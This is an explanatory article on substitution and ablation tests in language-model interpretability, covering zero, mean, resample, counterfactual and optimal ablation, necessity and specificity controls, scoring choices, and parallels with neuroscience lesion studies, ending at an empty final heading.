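# Replacing parts of a language model with simpler substitutes to find where computation happens

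## What a substitution test is

In a substitution test, an experimenter replaces one part of a trained neural network with something simpler, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much worse the network does at some task. If it does much worse, experimenters usually conclude that the original part did something the task needs. If it does about as well, either the original part contributed nothing to the task or the substitute contributes the same thing.

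Most of these experiments come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers run them partly for safety, because a developer who knew which parts of a language model carried its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, could monitor or remove those parts. It is much less certain that substitution tests can locate a capability that precisely, and their ability to do so depends a good deal on which substitute the experimenter uses.

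### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Each position in the text starts out as a vector, a list of numbers standing for the token there, and a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) then changes that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of this process. It treats the vector at each position as a shared channel, called the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result back. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later one adds its negative.

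A layer has two stages. If h is the stream on arrival, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Over all the layers, the final stream comes to a plain sum: the original token vectors plus everything that any component added. This is why substitution is easy to carry out. Each component's contribution is one term in the sum, and an experimenter can change that term directly, although every later component then reads a changed stream.

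The first stage, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes an attention pattern, the weights that say how much each token position reads from each earlier one, and it computes values, the vectors that carry the content. What a head adds to the stream at position t is

O · Σₛ A(t, s) · V · h(s)

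where A(t, s) is the weight that position t gives to position s, V is a matrix that extracts the content, and O is a matrix that writes it out. The weights themselves come from comparing a "query" vector at t with a "key" vector at s. Take a prompt that interpretability researchers use constantly: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The right continuation is "John". Some head has to carry that name to the end of the sentence, and some computation has to pick John over Mary. A head that reads from "John" and not from "Mary" makes the choice in its pattern, while the name itself travels in the values. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, so an experimenter can interfere with one and leave the other running.

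The second stage is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which transforms each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The outputs of σ are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the stream. Without σ, the block would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes information and the MLP blocks do much of the feature transformation and fact retrieval.

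The model also normalizes the stream before each component reads it. For any single input, this amounts to little more than multiplying the stream by a number, and theoretical work often leaves it out. In a substitution test, however, a new value in one place changes the overall size of the stream, so normalization changes the scale at which every later component reads everything else.

A component can be anything from one weight to a whole layer, so even a small model has many that could be replaced. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines small models that each have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and roughly 229,000 to 350,000 MLP neurons.

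### The loss gap

Call the model M and the component A. On an input x the component produces some output A(x). The experimenter runs M on x again with a substitute value in place of A(x), and lets every later step proceed as usual. Call the altered model M′. The formula in Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, is then

Δ = P(M′) − P(M)

where P is the average loss over the inputs of a chosen task. Loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse, so a positive gap means that the substitution did harm. Suppose the original model gives "John" a probability of 0.8 and the altered one gives it 0.3. With the usual logarithmic loss the two figures are 0.22 and 1.20, and the gap is 0.98.

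P can measure the distance from the correct answer or from the original model's predictions. Li and Janson use the second, which suits a study of what this model computes, mistakes included. They also insist that only the component may change. If the experimenter retrained the remaining parts after the substitution, the gap would measure how well a network can learn to perform without A, rather than what A was doing.

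### Four kinds of substitute

The gap measures how much the model benefits from whatever the original component has that the substitute lacks. Replacing the same component with different substitutes therefore measures different quantities.

The simplest substitute for a component's output is a constant vector, the same for every input. Researchers call this ablation. The constant may be zero, the component's average output, or a value fitted to do the least damage. A large gap means that the component's output carried useful information about the input, or that the constant itself did harm. It doesn't show how the component computed its output.

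A linear map, Wx + b, removes much less than a constant does. The experimenter fits W and b so that the map imitates the component. Its output still varies with the input, but only in proportion to changes in it. This removes the component's nonlinearity, such as a neuron that stays inactive unless two conditions both hold. A constant is a linear map with W set to zero, so if the experimenter fits both to the same loss on the same data, the best linear map can never do worse than the best constant, and the difference between their gaps shows how much of the component's usefulness was linear.

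With frozen attention, the experimenter fixes the pattern A(t, s) but still computes the values from the current input. The head still moves content, but the positions it reads from no longer depend on the input. In the example above, a head with a frozen pattern would still copy the fourth word, even when the sentence named the two people in the other order.

The last kind of substitute is the matching part of another model, such as the same MLP block from before a round of safety training. This graft isn't necessarily simpler than the part it replaces. But swapping the parts changes nothing where the two models agree, so the gap can only reflect their differences. Grafting is therefore well suited to finding where a round of training changed a model, but it is a poor way to learn how either model does something that both can do.

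### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a task if replacing it lowers performance, and sufficient if performance holds when everything else is replaced. In practice, both are matters of degree. Replacing almost anything reduces a network's capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani count a set of components as necessary only to the extent that removing it lowers performance more than removing a random set of the same size and composition.

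A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a circuit (a small set of connected components that together produce a behaviour) for the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head in the first layer carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the word vectors, the head or the neuron in a normal run removes the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. But if we copy them one at a time from the normal run into a run on some other text, only the neuron restores the behaviour, because its output already contains the result of everything upstream. The sufficiency test therefore finds the neuron but misses the word vectors and the head it depends on.

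According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking that several interventions agree: restoring the circuit's activity should bring the behaviour back, ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, replacing the circuit with something simpler should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples.

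### "Performance fell, so the computation was here"

Neuroscientists used this inference long before language models existed. They work out what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after losing it. Baker and Kravitz (2024), in *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways*, describe a classic case from the 1970s. Monkeys learned two tasks to get a reward. In one, they had to choose whichever of two covered food wells was closer to a landmark. In the other, they had to choose the correct one of two objects. Damage to the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, impaired only the landmark task, while damage to the temporal cortex, at the side, impaired only the object task.

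The contrast matters more than either result alone. If a lesion impairs task X and spares task Y, X may simply be the harder task, as *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* points out. A second lesion with the opposite effect rules out that explanation, and neuropsychologists call the pair a double dissociation. The monkey experiments helped establish the idea of one visual pathway for "what" and another for "where". Later anatomical work complicated this idea considerably by finding dense connections within each pathway and links between the two. A double dissociation also doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that the same pattern can arise in distributed networks, including artificial ones.

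Performance can also fall for reasons other than the loss of a computation. The psychologist Richard Gregory liked to illustrate this with a radio. Removing a part may make the radio howl, but that doesn't show the part was a howl suppressor. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a 2006 recording, Gregory explains that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works in changed surroundings. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes an experiment in which switching off a forebrain region in songbirds disrupted their behaviour, apparently because it disturbed a second region downstream. The behaviour recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity, even though the first was still switched off.

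Li and Janson describe the equivalent in a language model. Replacing a component's output deletes information, and the experimenter wants to measure the effect of that deletion. But the new value may also "spoof" the later components, either by making the model treat the input as a different one or by clashing with other components' outputs to produce a combination that never occurred in training. Both kinds of spoofing raise the loss, so the size of the increase alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the deletion.

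The opposite error is to read too much into a test that shows no fall in performance. Two structures in the primate brain, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each drive rapid eye movements. *Methods matter* reports that permanently removing either one causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. Someone who removed only one at a time and tested after recovery would wrongly conclude that neither structure contributes to these movements. Barez and colleagues name redundant pathways as a reason why strict necessity is hard to establish in language models too. Compensation can be faster in these models, since later components may compensate within the same run.

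*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) shows how misleading this approach can be, even on a chip that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, down to its 3,510 transistors, and ran three video games on it: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. All three games still started without any one of 1,565 transistors, and none started without any one of another 1,560. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were needed by only one game. A lesion study would label those as Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and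 one game happens to need a particular one at start-up while another does not.

Li and Subramani found something similar in language models. They extracted circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models. Removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. These circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits of individual neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but they shared few neurons from one example of a task to the next.

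Jonas and Kording attribute the lesions' limited results partly to the games. Starting a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so a failure to start reveals little about which function was lost. They suggest that the same lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step.

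## Choosing the task, the part, the measure and the controls

An experimenter has to choose a task before replacing anything. Jonas and Kording, for example, suggested testing a single arithmetic operation. The experimenter also has to decide how large a part to replace, how to score the result and what to compare it with. Any of these choices can change the conclusion, even with the same model and substitute.

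### A prediction that could fail

A hypothesis is easier to refute if it specifies the component, the substitute, the task and the size of the effect. "Layer 12 handles geography" is too vague, because almost any fall in performance on geography questions seems to support it. A more specific version is that replacing the MLP block in layer 12 with its average output will lower accuracy on capital cities by at least 20 percentage points, by more than the same substitution does in most other layers, and by at least twice as much as it lowers accuracy on addition. If accuracy on capitals doesn't fall, the block wasn't necessary. If replacing most other blocks lowers it as much, the fall reflects general damage. If accuracy on addition falls equally, the block matters, but not for geography in particular.

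The experimenter should fix the thresholds before seeing any results. Wang and Bagci (2026) did so in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, which damaged eight models in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting layers, and three were standard methods for making models smaller (compression). One registered prediction was that tasks would fail in a similar order under compression and under random damage, with a correlation of at least 0.7. The median correlation was 0.875. Other predictions failed. Under one compression method, the order did not carry over between models. On long tasks such as writing code, only 10 of 16 cases kept their place in the order. That result could easily have passed for support without a threshold, but it fell short of the required 75%, so Wang and Bagci limit their claims to short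 answers.

Claims about depth can have a pass rule too. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the prediction that probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal state, would start to work at an earlier layer for retrieval questions than for reasoning questions. The protocol fixed five depths and a minimum score, and the prediction passed only if the confidence interval for the difference in depth excluded zero. The difference was 13.6 percentage points of the model's depth, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.3, so the prediction passed, but the interval is too wide to show how large the difference is with much precision. A later analysis used 21 depths and a different definition of where a probe starts to work, and the paper labels it as not preregistered.

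The model also needs to score well above chance on the task before any part is replaced, so that its score can fall. Li and Subramani's study of circuits included true-or-false logic questions on which one model scored 51%, when guessing would give 50%. No substitution could have lowered that score much, so we can't learn anything about the circuit from the small effect of removing it.

### The size of the part

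If the part is too large, the test lumps together components that do different things. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from the model Qwen3-8B and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Removing certain layers, including layer 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. They then removed the 32 attention heads of layer 35 one at a time. A few of these removals lowered accuracy by about 60 points each, and most had almost no effect. Testing only the whole layer would not have shown that the effect depends on a handful of heads. A single head may not be the natural unit either, because heads in this model share keys and values in groups, and heads in the same group had similar effects.

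Smaller parts bring a different problem: the parts involved may change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani measured this on their six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, a question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They used 1,000 examples of each task and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

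Substituting every component separately on every example would take too long, so they estimated the effects. Each input x has a corrupted twin x′, such as the same sentence with the two names swapped. If a component's output is a(x) on the first and a(x′) on the second, the estimated effect of swapping them is

(a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the log-probability of the correct answer. The first factor is how far the output would move, and the second is how sensitive the answer is to such a move. Li and Subramani used two refinements of this idea, which researchers call attribution methods. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two inputs, while RelP computes it through a modified version of the model's backward pass.

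For each example, they kept the top 10% of components. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of that task's examples, and "reuse" as the share of an example's kept components that belong to the circuit. When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, median reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. When they were individual MLP neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

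High reuse is less impressive than it looks in some of these models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 of them. EAP-IG picked almost only MLP blocks, and the model has just 26. Two circuits that each include most of those 26 blocks must overlap heavily, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logic and for the Mary-and-John task were identical.

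Low reuse can also mislead. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani tried a third kind of unit, the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the model's internal vector as a small number of active entries from a large dictionary. They found 256 features that recurred across examples of the Mary-and-John task, and removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name practically impossible. In their explanation, the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from one sentence to the next. An experimenter who tested only the recurring features would have concluded that features don't matter for this task.

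Feature circuits needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, but features otherwise behaved much like neurons, so switching from neurons to features didn't remove the trade-off. Whole heads and blocks suit claims about what all examples of a task have in common, while smaller units are better for claims about what separates one task from another.

### The measure

When loss measures the distance from the original model's predictions, its usual form is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

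Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p′(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to token y, and p′(y) is the altered model's. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Loss against correct answers can move in either direction, because a substitution that happens to fix one of the model's mistakes lowers it. Correct answers are still the better choice for studying what a model can do.

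Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, usually over ordinary text. It tends to hide damage to rare skills. If one token in a thousand depends on a skill, and the loss on those tokens rises by 3, average loss rises by 0.003 and perplexity by 0.3%.

Accuracy only records whether the correct answer comes out on top. Suppose a model answers four multiple-choice questions, with these probabilities before and after a substitution:

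| Question | Correct answer, before | Strongest rival, before | Correct answer, after | Strongest rival, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The model gets the first three right and the fourth wrong both before and after the replacement, so accuracy stays at 75%. Average loss rises from 0.57 to 1.18, and perplexity from 1.8 to 3.2. The component supplied most of the model's confidence on this task, but someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that it did nothing.

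The same thing happens in real models. Rodolà (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Quantized models that kept their classification accuracy still returned a different top result for 14 to 46% of searches. Rounding can change the top result when the margin between the two highest scores is small. If rounding can shift any score by up to e, the highest score may fall by e while the second highest rises by e, so the top result is safe only when the margin exceeds 2e. Training a classifier widens the margin between the correct class and the others, but nothing comparable separates the best search result from the second best.

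How the model has to give its answer matters at least as much. Song and colleagues removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they scored the models by the likelihood of the answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance when the models had to write until they reached an answer on the same exam.

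This casts some doubt on another of Song and colleagues' conclusions, that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. They scored their key-lookup and commonsense tests by likelihood but GSM8K by written answers, so the difference in depth may come partly from the scoring. A multiple-choice maths test gives their conclusion some independent support, because removing middle layers lowered scores even under likelihood scoring, but the drops were small, at most 6 to 8 points.

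In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and asked it the same questions in nine languages, both as multiple choice and for written answers. Of the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both ways, the damaged model could answer 39% in Swahili and 12% in English only as multiple choice. For these questions, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from most likely to third or fourth most likely. When the researchers drew ten answers per question instead of taking the most likely one, the correct answer appeared almost as often as before the damage (56.3% against 57.0%). A wrong written answer is therefore weak evidence that the removed weights stored the fact.

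Any comparison between formats has to allow for guessing. Wang and Bagci use the score

c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

where a is the damaged model's accuracy, a₀ the intact model's, and κ the accuracy of guessing. Suppose accuracy falls from 65% to 45% on two tests. If one offers four options, the model has lost half of what it had above chance. If the other requires a written answer, where guessing is worth nothing, it has lost less than a third.

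Even with this correction, Wang and Bagci found that writing an answer was more fragile than choosing one. They model the remaining score as exp(−n·h), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in a given format. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large for a bare written answer as for a choice, and 8 times as large when the model had to write the answer twice in a fixed template. When damage halves the score for choosing, a bare answer would keep about 35% of its score and the template less than 1%. But most of the template's extra fragility had little to do with knowledge. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. When they counted any output that contained the answer as correct, the template's n fell from 8 to 1.9 times that of choosing.

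Free-form answers can also hide damage. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) describes tests of whether models can extract an answer from reasoning supplied to them. With the reasoning deleted, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems from a 2025 maths competition when it could write freely, because it worked them out itself. It solved none when it had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". A substitution test that allows free writing has the same weakness, since the model may reach the answer in another way. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* recommends recording several properties of the output separately.

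This 2026 paper explains that after layers are removed, a model can end its answer normally but be wrong, or reach the length limit after giving the correct result.

Loss is not a safe default measure, because the same rise in loss can accompany very different behaviour. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to lose its ability to program in Perl and tested it by running the programs it wrote. When the average log-probability of correct Perl code had fallen by about 0.25 per token, the model had lost 76 to 93% of its original success rate with one training method, but only 8 to 15% with another. Loss is good for detecting that a component did something, but showing that the model can no longer perform a task requires testing it on that task, in more than one answer format.

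### Random sets and other tasks' circuits

The random set that Li and Subramani use as a baseline for necessity comes from outside the circuit and has the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. In full, their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

Suppose the model scores 90% intact, 70% without the random set and 25% without the circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5. Accuracy was measured on 200 examples per task that had not been used to find the circuits.

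This control says nothing about whether the circuit serves one task or all of them. For that, let D(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap = D(A, A) − the average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

Both terms concern accuracy on the same task, so the gap can't arise just because one task is more fragile than another. Tasks do differ in fragility. Wang and Bagci found that they failed in nearly the same order under different kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90.

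Li and Subramani's averages, apart from reuse, where the figure is the median, were as follows:

| Unit and attribution method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The circuits in the first row recur across examples, and removing them does far more harm than removing random sets. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that they had found the mechanism for the task. Only the specificity gap counts against that conclusion. The pattern held whether Li and Subramani replaced outputs with zero or with their average.

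They also tried removing only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This worked for addition, cutting the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the intended one, or more. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task.

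These results come from small models and questions with short answers, so larger models may separate their tasks more cleanly. The random control is also weak when a circuit contains more than 20 of a model's 26 MLP blocks, because too few blocks remain outside it to form a matching set. This makes the necessity figures for the Gemma models hard to interpret. Li and Subramani found that in a model with only 272 heads and blocks, a random set could do as much damage on the colour task as the circuit.

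A single random set is also a noisy comparison. When Wang and Bagci repeated the same random damage at the same strength, accuracy on a given test differed by a median of 12 points between the two runs. A targeted set that does 10 points more harm than one random set may therefore differ from it only by chance. It is safer to draw many random sets and report how many do as much harm as the targeted set.

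The kind of random set also matters. Seo and Kim (2026) found this in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* when they tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. They chose sparse-autoencoder features that were more active on cyberattack texts than on ordinary ones, and trained the model to suppress the corresponding directions in its internal vectors. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 43.0% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Suppressing random features from the same dictionary lowered it to 30.2%, and suppressing arbitrary directions lowered it to 32.4%, so random choices reproduced about two thirds to four fifths of the effect. With much weaker suppression, the chosen features did more harm than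 random features, about as much as arbitrary directions, and less than arbitrary directions adjusted to have the same initial strength.

Seo and Kim also asked the strongly suppressed models to write answers to 100 questions about cyberattacks. The model with the chosen features suppressed returned nothing for 91 questions, and the model with arbitrary directions suppressed returned nothing for 90. Both models had largely lost the ability to write, although the multiple-choice score had looked like a loss of specific knowledge.

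Even a circuit that passes both controls may depend on the method that found it. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

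## Replacing a part with a constant

The result of an ablation depends heavily on the value the experimenter substitutes. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, setting a typical component's output to zero produces a gap about nine times as large as setting it to a well-chosen constant.

### The values experimenters put in

As before, A(x) is the component's output on input x. Let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on x when the experimenter sets that output to a, and let X and X′ be two independent random inputs from the task. E is the average over such inputs, and L is the loss.

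| Ablation | What replaces A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average output over the task |
| Resample | A(X′), the output on another random input |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), the output on π(x), an edited copy of x |
| Counterfactual mean | E[A(π(X′))], the average output over edited copies |
| Optimal | a*, the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] |

Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a part's output with the constant a* that minimizes the model's average loss. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the part's mean output and adjust it in small steps that lower the loss.

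In resampling, the substituted value changes from run to run, but as in zero, mean and optimal ablation, it doesn't depend on x. Li and Janson call any method with this property a total ablation. Counterfactual ablation is only partial. In the Mary-and-John task, π replaces the names with other random names, such as Charlie and David, but keeps the rest of the sentence, so the component's output on the edited prompt still carries information about x. Adding random noise to A(x) is also partial, because some of the original signal survives.

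A component has a separate output at every position in the text, so the "constant" is often a list of vectors, one per position. These vectors can accidentally preserve information that the replacement was meant to remove. If the average is taken over thousands of prompts of different lengths and only one reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own output, which identifies the prompt. Li and Janson avoid this by using one pooled average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also don't replace the output at the start-of-text marker, since it is the same for every input and heads may read from it when nothing else in the text stands out.

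### Deletion and spoofing

A small example separates deletion, the loss of what A(x) carried about x, from spoofing, the harm done by the new value itself.

Consider a component that outputs 0 or 4, equally often. The next stage turns 0 into 0 and 4 into 4, so the intact model returns 0 or 4 as well. The next stage has never received a 2 in training, and it happens to turn 2 into 10. It turns some other value, say 1, into 2. If we measure squared error against the intact model, the ablations cost the following:

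| Ablation | Value put in | Result of the next stage | Error when the original is 0 | Error when the original is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Resample | 0 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 0 or 16 | 16 or 0 | 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 10 | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| Optimal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the next stage returns some number c whatever the input, the average error is

½c² + ½(c − 4)² = 4 + (c − 2)²

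The 4 is the loss from deletion. Without the component's information, the model can't do better than returning 2 every time. The term (c − 2)² is the loss from spoofing, which is 4 for zero ablation and 64 for mean ablation. Resampling sets c to either 0 or 4, and both values add 4.

When the component's output is replaced with 0, the next stage still works normally because the component sometimes outputs 0, but it treats every input as one of those cases. The component never outputs the mean here, so the next stage's response to it is arbitrary.

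Spoofing can increase logarithmic loss without limit. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information were missing, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead replaces the component's output with its output for the other input, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite.

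### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

The proof takes only a few lines. For a fixed value a, let

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

This is the average loss when a replaces the component's output on every input. It is also the gap, because the intact model has zero loss when measured against its own predictions. By definition, a* minimizes g.

Any other total ablation substitutes a value B, which may be fixed or random but doesn't depend on the input. Because B and X are independent, we can find the gap by averaging over the inputs for each value of B, then averaging over those values, which gives E[g(B)]. Since g(B) is always at least g(a*), its average is too, so no total ablation can have a smaller gap than the optimal constant.

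The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, where the value depends on x. If we average over only the inputs that lead to a given value, we no longer get g of that value. A partial ablation can therefore have a smaller gap than the optimal constant.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all remove the same information about x, so deletion can't explain why one has a larger gap than another. Li and Janson therefore conclude that if zero ablation has a larger gap than optimal ablation, the whole difference is due to spoofing.

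The optimal gap may still include some spoofing. If the next stage in the example could return only 0, 4 or 10, the optimal gap would be 8, and half of that would be spoofing that no constant could avoid. Li and Janson expect this problem with components that normally carry strong and exact information, since there may be no value that is neutral for later components. The search for a* can also miss the true minimum, which makes the measured gap somewhat too large.

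### How much of the gap is spoofing

Li and Janson applied all six ablations to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They replaced each of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately, and measured the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions:

| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
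|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing (harm caused by the substitute) accounts for at least 89% of the gap measured by zero ablation, 82% for resample ablation and 67% for mean ablation.

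Spoofing inflates some gaps more than others. The rank correlations show that this also changes the components' order of importance, especially under zero ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the substituted value rarely clashes with the other components' outputs. Optimal ablation agrees best with this reference.

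Counterfactual ablation is still an imperfect standard. Its gap is close to the optimal gap for the median component, but its average gap is more than eight times as large, so a few components must have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. This is probably because a head that normally carries "John" to the end of the sentence carries "David" when its output comes from the edited prompt. Later components then receive a specific wrong name, which is worse than receiving no name.

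The choice of substitute can also change where a fact seems to be stored. In causal tracing, an experimenter takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", disrupts the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", and then restores the original output of one part of the model at a time. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that part probably helps to recall the fact. Researchers originally disrupted the vectors with random noise, but Li and Janson replaced them with an optimal constant in the larger model GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The optimal constant therefore concentrates the recovery in fewer layers and makes it larger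 there. Li and Janson acknowledge that it is still unclear whether this helps anyone to edit facts.

### When the mean does worse than zero

The mean is the best constant in one special case. Suppose the model's output depends linearly on the component's value, so that M(x, a) = K(x)·a + b(x), where K(x) is statistically independent of the component's output A(x). Replacing A(x) with a constant a then changes the model's output by K(x)·(a − A(x)), and the average squared change is smallest when a is the mean of A(x). We have less reason to expect the mean to do well as the later computation becomes more nonlinear.

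Replacing a component's output with its mean can even do more damage than skipping the component. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this on the last MLP block of Mistral 7B. The intact model's perplexity was 11.3. Skipping the block raised it by 3.05, while replacing the block's output with its mean raised it by 4.51. Salfati concludes that the block's value lies in how its output varies from token to token, rather than in its average. The claim about the average is reasonable, since putting the average back didn't help. But skipping the block is the same as setting its output to zero, so both substitutes removed all the variation, and comparing them can't show how much the variation matters. By the argument above, the best constant would have raised perplexity by at most 3.05, so at least 1.46 of the increase from using the mean came from spoofing. These figures come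 from only 16 passages, so their exact size is uncertain.

The mean can be a poor substitute when a component's outputs cluster around two values with little in between, as in the worked example. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama's *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* therefore proposes "peak ablation", which uses the most common value instead. The paper tests this on individual entries of the vectors that attention heads compute before writing to the stream. Replacing half of these entries in Mistral 7B lowered next-token accuracy from 60% to 51% with the peak, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. Resampling lowered it to between 18% and 27%, but this form of resampling was unusually harsh because the values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-written text rather than from other inputs in the same dataset.

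This order didn't always hold. In a model that classifies images, Pochinkov and colleagues found no significant difference between the peak, the mean and zero. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, zero did better than the peak once they had replaced 90% of the entries. A rule based only on how often a component produces each value can't always be right, because the best constant also depends on how later components use it.

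### Matching the value to the question

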